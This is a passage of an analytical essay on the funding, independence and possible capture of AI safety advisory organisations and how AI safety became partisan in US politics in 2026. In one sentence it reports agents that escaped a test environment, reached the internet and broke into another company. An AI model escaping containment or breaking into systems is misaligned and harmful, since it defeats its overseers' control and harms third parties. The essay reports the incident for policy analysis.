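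A map of this kind will find connections in almost any small field, because specialists tend to share employers, funders and friends. The Stanford Review did not count people with similar ties who stayed out of the campaign or opposed it, so readers cannot tell whether people with those ties were more likely to join. A grant also does not show that a claim is false. Coefficient funds Redwood, which gives sceptics good reason to read Redwood's 91-page report on the incident closely, but the report's accuracy has to be judged on its evidence.

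Shared funding does affect how much weight agreement deserves. If ten groups with the same main funder recommend licensing, their recommendations are not ten independent opinions, because the funder may have chosen the groups for similar reasons and they may share its mistakes. An official could learn more from one group that reached the same conclusion with a different funder and different assumptions.

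### What the protections leave open

Organisations try to reassure officials by publishing their donors, barring funders from interfering, limiting their reliance on any one donor or refusing company money.

Epoch AI publishes the most detail about its donors, with a date and an amount for nearly every large gift. The Center for Global Development, a poverty think tank unconnected to AI safety, sets a lower threshold and lists grants above $30,000, according to CGD's *Our Funding*. CSET's *Funding Policy* sorts donors into bands. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top band, "$10,000,000+", which does not show whether it gave $11 million or $100 million. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) thanks "a diverse group of organizations and individuals" without naming any, so readers cannot check how diverse the group is.

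Even a published list of funders can mislead. IAPS's *Governance* states that its money comes "solely" from nonprofit philanthropies and individuals, but another version of the page, which Longterm Wiki checked in March 2026, also listed allied governments as funders. Horizon's largest listed grant for 2022, $6.5 million, came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable funds for other donors, so the filing does not show whose money it was. Few aides will look up a funding page before a meeting, so disclosures are more likely to be seen in the text itself. Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy, stated in an article about AI philanthropy that Coefficient is its primary funder. A briefing paper could likewise name its organisation's primary funder on the first page.

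Rules against interference, often called firewalls, mostly protect conclusions. CGD refuses money that "seeks to impose limits or restrictions on the independence of our research". Before Epoch AI takes on a client, it asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". GovAI's *Conflict of interest*, a policy from before it became a separate organisation, rules out donations "that we believe might compromise the independence or accuracy of our work", so GovAI itself decides which donations to refuse. CSET makes staff declare outside interests and can remove them from a project, but it keeps the register internal. These rules don't affect which organisations a funder creates, and they can't stop a researcher from worrying about whether a grant will be renewed.

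A limit on any one donor's share would deal with that worry more directly, because an organisation that gets a third of its income from Coefficient can survive a quarrel with it. Coefficient reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source, and it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to encourage this. The published funding policies of CSET, Epoch AI, GovAI and IAPS set no such limit. Even with a limit, an organisation could add a new donor and still depend on the same people's money. For example, Lightcone Commons, a grantmaker announced in 2026, is getting its initial money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others.

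Under its policy, GovAI "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations", and IAPS has a similar rule. CSET, however, lists Apple, Google's research arm, Microsoft and Nvidia among its smaller donors. Refusing company money removes an obvious conflict of interest but makes an organisation more dependent on the few philanthropies that fund this work. It also may not keep out indirect company funding. One of CSET's donors is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A think tank that accepts only nonprofit money could take a grant from such a fund without breaking its rule.

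New donors may soon make the field less dependent on Coefficient. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at about $37.8 billion in March 2026, and the company has since gone public. Leicht doubts in *The Flood* that more money will bring more variety, because only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to spend it and most of them think alike about tactics. The new money also depends on how well the AI industry does. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their valuations. Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth is heavily exposed to AI as well. An organisation with ten donors, none of them dominant, could therefore still lose most of its income if AI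 shares fell.

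## Can AI companies capture the organisations that advise on them?

GovAI and IAPS refuse donations from companies, but a company can influence an adviser in other ways. It may control the models the adviser wants to test, or employ the adviser's friends. Critics fear *capture*, in which a regulator or adviser comes to serve an interested party instead of the public, but capture is much harder to prove than to allege.

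### What would prove capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulatory capture as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest is, in terms that others could dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry sought this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

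A rule that merely suits an industry does not meet this standard, because the benefit may be a coincidence or a by-product of serving the public. Carpenter and Moss compare the usual evidence of capture to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son days before the death, which gives the police reason to investigate the son but not to convict him. They also re-examine an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroad regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would come to see things as the railroads did. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

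The same caution applies to statistics. Carpenter's chapter in the book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, points out that officials' decisions may match an industry's wishes because the industry's interests coincide with the public's, or because officials are representing the industry in the ordinary way.

Carpenter and Moss wrote about regulators, but their standard can be adapted to advisers. Good evidence of capture would be that an organisation dropped a finding after a company threatened to withhold its next model. An official deciding whom to consult can act on weaker evidence. If advisers go easy on a company because they like the people there, and the company never asked them to, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, but the official would still be getting slanted advice.

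### Two attempts to map company influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks in the United States and Europe, but nobody then working for a general-purpose AI developer. Wei showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

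Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. A company might argue that regulation would make America lose a race with China, or publish a voluntary safety policy that becomes the starting point for a law. Experts in 13 interviews named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners. Academic capture came up in ten interviews. Here companies influence research through funding or through the computing power that academics lack, and three experts thought something similar could happen in think tanks. Experts in nine interviews named information management, in which companies withhold facts about their models or release only the flattering ones.

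Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how much it changed any policy. Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through referrals, and showing people a list may have prompted them to name items on it. The study covered only companies and left out other interests that influence policy, such as philanthropic funders. Gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work, and RAND has itself faced questions about a funder's influence.

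Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, relied on published reports instead of interviews. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. The team used these discussions, along with research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, to draw up a list that grew to 27 patterns of corporate capture. They refined and tested the list on 100 news articles, 25 of which they had collected themselves. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two researchers read each article, and the team counted 249 instances of these patterns. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and efforts to get around existing laws.

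The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the team collected but in only 3% of those from Reuters. The patterns were also hard to identify consistently. Before comparing notes, the two readers had marked exactly the same patterns in 21 articles and had no patterns in common in 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any instances they could not agree on.

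Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to determine how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Several of the patterns they describe, such as hyping a technology or complaining of unfair rules, are attempts to persuade. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, these attempts would count as capture only if they had moved policy away from the public interest.

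### Access, jobs, friends, shares and data

Neither study focused on AI safety organisations, but many of the same channels could affect them. An organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities needs access before release, and where no law requires this, the company decides who gets it. Testers who publish a damning report may worry about losing access to the next model. Companies also have reasons to want testers who find faults, however. OpenAI, for example, let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra even after the institute had found weaknesses in GPT-5. This is reassuring when a company can fix the faults before launch. But a conclusion that a model should not be released at all would hurt the company far more, and the GPT-5 case is little guide to how a company would respond.

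People also move between AI safety organisations and companies. One of Wei's interviewees compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible experts had ties to the industry or hoped to work in it later. A researcher who hopes to join Anthropic in two years has a reason to be gentle with it now. Former employees are harder to predict. They may keep their old employer's assumptions, but they know which questions to ask, and some become harsh critics, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic.

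Friendships with people at AI companies are harder to regulate than jobs there. An AI ethics researcher told Wei about asking a small circle of people at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind. A large share had. The story shows how common such ties are, and that people with ties can remain critical. Many interviewees doubted that any targeted measure could remove the influence of shared backgrounds and social status.

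Marriage is easier to deal with because it usually joins two people's finances. US law generally bars executive branch officials from working on matters that affect a spouse's financial interests. An AI safety organisation could likewise keep researchers off any report about a partner's employer.

Companies can give gifts other than money. One of Wei's interviewees mentioned speaking invitations too small for ethics rules to cover, and another had been to dinners where "gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition". Shares may be a more serious problem. People who leave an AI company may keep shares worth more than many years of a nonprofit salary, and a strict law could reduce the value of those shares. A ban on company donations does not cover them, because they belong to the employee rather than the organisation. Declarations of staff interests would, but outsiders cannot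 check a register that stays internal, as CSET's does.

An adviser with no personal tie to a company may still depend on its data. Wei's interviewees complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and that companies publicise selected examples of responsible behaviour. A former congressional staffer likened a technical argument with a company to disputing strategy with the military, which knows the statistics far better and can produce more of them. An AI safety organisation could report a company's figures accurately and still mislead an official, because the company chose which figures to release. The organisation can reduce this risk by saying which figures it was able to check.

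Companies may be able to capture advisory organisations without changing anyone's mind. The same former staffer told Wei that companies can support people who already agree with them, much as a philanthropic funder can favour one outlook by choosing which organisations to fund.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test AI models. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, when other leading models had managed less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that Epoch had not disclosed this until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. One of Epoch's contractors complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing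 the funding earlier.

OpenAI could also see many of the problems and their solutions. A model trained on them might score well without being good at mathematics. Besiroglu said that Epoch could check models independently with a holdout set, a group of problems that OpenAI had not seen. But in *bruce's Shortform*, an Effective Altruism Forum user linked to a post by Epoch's Elliot Glazer as evidence that this set did not exist yet. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. A commenter on the thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* wanted it in writing, because breaking a binding agreement would expose OpenAI to more legal risk.

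Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Under those terms, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see all of them except the holdout set, while Epoch is free to test any model and publish the results. Epoch admitted that it had not communicated clearly enough. Its published list of donations would not reveal a similar deal today, because the list leaves out payments for contract work such as FrontierMath.

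Nobody quoted in these accounts showed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems or that Epoch had changed a result to please it, so the affair is not a proven case of capture. But Epoch had agreed to keep its funder secret. Readers needed to know who the funder was to judge o3's score, and contributors had needed to know to decide whether to take part. An official using a benchmark to judge how fast AI is advancing would also want to know who funded it. Epoch could have avoided most of the damage by refusing, before the work began, to keep the secret.

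### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said that officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), however, reports that a department spokesman said it had selected Chris Fall as the next director, and that another official thanked Burns but said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

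Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had declined to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Mitchell also cites a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite that declaration.

None of these reports mentions a biased decision by Burns, though he had little time to make one. His past employment was enough to end his usefulness to this White House. The objection also seems to have been to one company more than to the industry, since a general rule against people with business ties to technology would have excluded David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI until March.

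There was still a reasonable case for caution. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* reported that Fall was involved in talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. If Burns had stayed, he might have been negotiating with his former employer. He could have recused himself from decisions about Anthropic, but the centre would then have lost its director's judgement on some of the models that most worried the government.

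Excluding Burns also meant losing someone who knew from the inside how two of the leading AI companies build their models. Fall had a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of running government research programmes, but Financial Express lists no work at an AI company for him. He resigned after three months. If past work at an AI company disqualifies people, the state must choose from the small group who understand advanced AI but have never helped to build it. AI safety organisations employ some of that group, but the same rule would disqualify many of their staff.

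An organisation that wants every administration's trust cannot protect itself completely against this. It can disclose where its staff used to work and keep them off projects about those companies. These measures address suspicions of bias, but they would not help much with a government that objects to the company itself.

### Who gains from AI safety, and who gains from the charge of capture?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often welcome regulation because it keeps competitors out. Some critics apply this argument to AI. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. NDTV reported that in July 2026, when the administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models, he said regulation should deal with security risks and not shield American companies from foreign competition. On this view, an AI safety organisation that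 recommends licensing helps big companies keep out start-ups that can't afford the paperwork.

Critics on the other side of politics have made similar charges. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collected arguments that companies benefit from talk of extinction because it makes their products seem powerful and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. It warned that well-meaning academics and civil society groups could unintentionally promote corporate interests. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) criticised the AI safety movement, in which it included technology executives, for meeting regulators and proposing "industry-friendly solutions". It also warned that the most visible people in industry and academia could capture regulation while most researchers in the field went unheard.

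Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety research can help companies avoid binding law. They point to Anthropic's response to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced AI. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "nascency" of the science of testing models "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies can then offer voluntary tests instead of legal duties and present themselves as the authorities on how to run them. Yew and Judge, both affiliated with an AI safety centre at Berkeley, do not claim that the tests fail to protect anyone.

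This argument applies to AI safety organisations because many of them design such tests. A group might develop a test in the hope that a law will require it, and a company might then cite the test as proof that no law is needed. This would be capture only if the company had influenced what the group built or recommended. The group can make such misuse harder by stating in its report what the test cannot detect and whether it thinks voluntary testing is enough.

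Stigler's theory predicts that captured advisers will recommend too much regulation, while Yew and Judge worry that they will recommend too little. Like Yew and Judge, most of the experts Wei interviewed feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of them doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier when training a model already costs billions of dollars. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that companies which favour regulation in public are often much less supportive in private. This evidence is from early 2024, and companies' aims may have changed since, but it counts against the idea that the industry as a whole wanted strict laws.

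Companies and investors can use warnings about capture to lobby against regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some who give these warnings, since saying that a new regulator would serve the largest firms is also an argument for having no regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as one argument against a central government regulator for AI. It adds that other groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, could also try to shape the rules in their favour. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public will turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise, even though those companies have their own interests.

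These dangers are real, but they do not by themselves justify having no regulation. Carpenter and Moss distinguish *strong* capture, in which the public would be better off if the government scrapped or completely replaced the regulation, from *weak* capture, in which special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public still gains. They think weak capture is probably common and that the usual remedy is to limit the special interests' influence. The warning in *Law Proofing the Future* could even support the case for AI safety organisations, because lawmakers who can consult independent experts depend less on the companies.

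Carpenter and Moss also note that activists can capture a regulation if they value something, such as safety, more than the public does. An AI safety organisation could therefore capture a regulation itself. By the same standard of proof, a law that the organisation wanted would be evidence of capture only if someone could show that the law went against the public interest and that the organisation's efforts had helped to bring this about.

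An official who wants to know whether an organisation favours the companies can learn more from its record on individual bills than from either theory. The suspicion is much weaker if the organisation has backed several measures that the companies it works with opposed, and kept doing so after they gave it access to their models. An organisation whose recommendations softened soon after it gained access deserves closer questioning, although it might have learned something that changed its mind.

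### Capture by government

Advisers can also become dependent on a government. In June 2026, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wrote a little over three weeks after President Trump's executive order on testing. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that some people argue the centre's later informal reporting to a White House office could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The former officials who described the arrangement asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions.

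A president cannot give such orders to a nonprofit, but a government can stop inviting it to meetings, leave its staff off expert panels or end a research partnership. The nonprofit's researchers may then leave out a conclusion that would annoy the minister, without being asked, because they think they can do more good if the minister keeps listening. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, warns that universities increasingly rely on support from government and corporations, which can make them less independent when they assess policy. An AI safety organisation that takes no government money may still depend on access to officials, since it has little influence without it.

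Such omissions are hard for outsiders to detect. A private briefing leaves no public record, and a government rarely announces why it has stopped consulting someone. If an organisation also publishes the assessment behind a briefing, readers can see whether it criticises the government it advises, but not what it softened in the briefing. Officials who were there could compare the two, but they have little reason to complain if the briefing was less critical of them than the published version.

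## How did AI safety advice come to be seen as partisan in the United States?

When Schiff and Schiff emailed state legislators about AI in 2021, few American politicians had a party line on it. By the autumn of 2026, a Republican president was calling the danger from AI a hoax and accusing Democrats of stoking panic. Yet most Republican voters wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. An organisation that hopes to advise both parties needs to know why their leaders disagreed about AI so much more than their voters did.

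### From Biden's order to Trump's

The clearest case of a president acting on advice about catastrophic AI risk was Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which RAND reportedly helped to draft. Advisers such as Jeff Alstott had approached both parties in Congress, but the best-known result of the advice was an order signed by a Democratic president.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A few weeks later, at an AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that those who built would win the future, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Advisers lost the main federal policy that their work had influenced, and the political appointees who had wanted it left with Biden. The administration kept the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it CAISI, so Axios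 slightly overstates the change when it writes that Trump's first year dismantled every meaningful safety effort of the Biden years.

In the spring of 2026 the administration turned back towards testing because Anthropic's Mythos could find security flaws very quickly, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it. The Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that on 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

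The order revived government testing of models, which many AI safety organisations favour, but without the kind of legal duties Biden had imposed. It did less to give those organisations access to officials. While the White House was preparing its plans, officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and considered a working group of technology executives and officials. Axios does not mention any nonprofit being briefed or considered for the group. The White House had pushed Collin Burns out of CAISI that April, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic.

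### July to November 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped its test environment, reached the internet and broken into another company, Hugging Face. AI safety organisations had long relied on laboratory tests and forecasts to show officials that a model might evade control, but they could now cite an incident that the developer had admitted.

The same month, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and other firms signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to get involved in regulating AI. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) puts the signatories in the thousands, while the Stanford Review counted about 1,300. Lawmakers could now ask people who built the models about the danger. This made nonprofit advisers less necessary, but it also made their warnings easier to believe.

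On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post on X saying that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before 2030. The post drew 170 million views, according to the conservative blogger DataRepublican, who gave a first-hand account of the reaction on the right in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. Prominent Democrats and AI executives quoted the post. Right-wing influencers asked whether it was part of a campaign, traced the money behind nonprofits such as METR, and kept finding links to effective altruism (EA). David Sacks had made a similar argument about the funders in 2025. He and his podcast co-hosts now suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season, according to Basu (*I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

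Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown.

Trump responded on 14 September by posting that the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. He put the warnings in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Until then the administration had mostly opposed regulation, but now the president had also told his supporters that belief in the risk belonged to the other party. By the middle of September, a Republican aide could look disloyal for asking an AI safety organisation for a briefing, a request that would have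 counted as research in August.

By the next day the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The slogan extended the dispute to the effective altruism movement. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described an administration effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

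A memo against EA began circulating in the White House in the week of 21 September. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was a Trump political adviser who does not work there, though later coverage often called it a White House memo. The memo alleges that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, though he says he is not a member.

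Of all these events, the memo looks the most likely to have led officials to turn down meetings with advisers, since many AI safety organisations have funders or staff from the movement, but there is little direct evidence that it did. Curi and Caputo describe only one rebuff, which came months before the memo and involved a company. When Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump.

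On 29 September, five days after that story appeared, Amodei signed an agreement with Trump at the White House, as did the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The label evidently did not exclude someone whose cooperation the president wanted, but few AI safety organisations have anything comparable to offer him.

The *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* is under 400 words long. It calls for each company to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, and an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee at each company is to receive the reports, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία στον Λευκό Οίκο για τέσσερα επίπεδα ελέγχου της AI* (2026). The companies choose their own evaluators, need not publish the findings and face no stated penalty, as Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* points out. Trump called the deal "morally binding", while Musk said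 the executives had agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked Congress to require testing and incident reports instead.

AI safety organisations that test models could find work under this agreement, but they would work for the companies, and officials might never see the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Outside advisers' influence may depend on who sits on it.

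On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for*). Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes but expects a strong law on advanced AI early in 2027. Hashim writes for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* is more cautious, because most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, Trump keeps his veto, and Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes.

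From January, Democrats will also control hearings and subpoenas, and they plan to question AI companies about safety incidents. AI safety organisations can therefore expect more invitations to testify, mostly from Democrats. An organisation that accepts them all could look more Democratic by the summer, even if its advice stays the same.

### The administration's reasons

Trump's main argument is that if the United States slows down alone, Chinese companies will gain time to catch up. Officials also fear damage to the economy and to a stock market that AI shares have lifted. These drawbacks are real, and Altman accepted that pacing would have some. But he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and he asked the government to help with international coordination. The dispute depends partly on whether China would honour an agreement to slow down.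 AI safety specialists have no special authority on that question, and an adviser who recommends a slowdown should tell officials so.

The administration also distrusts the people giving the warnings. Vance said he felt a "bit weird" about AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that could ruin them. Vance's remark recalls George Stigler's suspicion of firms that welcome regulation.

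Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir and a Trump ally, made a broader argument against rule by experts. In a post quoted in ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), he compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He argued that in both, a small enlightened group claims special knowledge of the future and concludes that it must restrict everyone else for their own good. Sankar has a commercial interest in the debate, because Palantir sells AI software to the government, but he has a point. Nobody elected the staff of AI safety organisations, and experts have no better claim than voters to decide how much growth to give up for safety. The objection is much weaker against advice to Congress, because legislators can reject the advice and voters can remove the legislators. The objection also applies to the technology executives who advise Trump.

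Republicans who suspect that effective altruists do not share conservative values are right on average. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey of the movement leaned left. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, a conservative critique, blames the movement's Democratic voting partly on the philosopher Peter Singer's views on abortion and infanticide. The survey suggests a simpler reason, since the average respondent was 32 and highly educated.

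Those politics are a fair reason to check the advice closely, especially on questions of value, but they have no bearing on whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Economist, in a leader that Hindustan Times ran as *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, argued that critics of AI doom find it easier "to play the nerd than the ball", though it agreed with them that effective altruism reaches some odd conclusions. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misread them, and that global health had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI.

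The administration's actions also do not fully match its rhetoric. In June it asked companies to let the government test models before release, and in September it asked them to hire outside evaluators. It therefore accepts much of AI safety organisations' case for testing. However, it rejects legal requirements and a general slowdown, and it increasingly rejects the people who recommend them.

### Party leaders and their voters

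Polls from October 2026 show that Democratic voters favour regulating AI more than Republican voters do, but most Republicans want more regulation too. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the widest survey, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers 1,000 likely voters in Georgia.

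| Respondents who said | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The federal government does too little to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | The Pulse of NH |
| The government should do more to regulate AI, instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves (Georgia only) | 82% | 61% | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | Los Angeles Times |
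| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | The Pulse of NH |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |

A majority of Republicans still wanted more regulation in the ABC and Georgia surveys, which followed a month of attacks on EA. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, including most Republicans, thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

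An adviser can't infer from general support for regulation which laws voters would accept. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll gave more weight than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China. In September a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

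Republicans also disagree with one another. In the ABC poll, 80% of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Some of the 80% may just have been expressing loyalty to Trump. AI safety organisations could still find a large audience among Republicans, though perhaps not among the people closest to the president.

Several Republicans in Congress back safeguards. Jay Obernolte of California introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Mike Lawler co-sponsored the bill for compulsory review by the National Security Agency, and Senator Ted Budd objected to reports that CAISI could no longer publish its findings. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) records that other Republicans broke with Trump in November over Nvidia's reinstatement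 of Jensen Huang as chief executive. They asked about officials' contacts with Nvidia's board and about national security, so they are not necessarily allies on AI safety.

Some Democrats have resisted safeguards. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress opposed it, although he signed a milder law on advanced AI a year later. In 2026 the resistance seems to have come more from donors and political operatives than from legislators. Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide, helps run Leading the Future, the pro-AI super PAC, alongside the Republican strategist Zac Moffatt. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

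### Three explanations

The simplest explanation, though an incomplete one, is that advisers worked with Democrats because Democrats held the White House when officials first wanted advice. If this were the full explanation, the next government would have dropped Biden's order because it was Biden's, then turned to its own advisers as the need arose, and the association with one party would have faded. Events up to June 2026 fit this account, and Britain fits it even better. A Conservative prime minister took up AI safety there in 2023, and the Labour government that followed kept his institute, which also shows that advising one party's government need not make the advice partisan. But the explanation does not account for why the attacks were fiercest in September 2026, when Biden had been out of office for 20 months and Trump had begun asking companies for their models.

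A second explanation is that opponents with money and a motive attached the partisan label. If so, the label would come from people with something to lose, appear when regulation looked likely, and target the advisers' identity instead of their evidence. Much of what happened in September fits this explanation. Sacks is a venture capitalist, the attacks followed a surge of demands for rules, and the memo discussed shrimp and abortion. Forlini describes the rhetoric as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it led to legislation.

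Commercial interest explains less of this than the industry's critics might expect. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democratic candidates and another for Republicans. The network wants light regulation whichever party governs, so it has good reason to keep the issue from becoming partisan. The industry was also divided. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to the network, while OpenAI's chief executive was calling for slower development. The partisan label came mainly from Trump's political allies, and Basu thinks Trump had a personal motive, because he had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement. Some influencers also appear to have linked AI safety to effective altruism on their own. The link had a factual basis, since the movement leans left and its donors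 fund much of the field.

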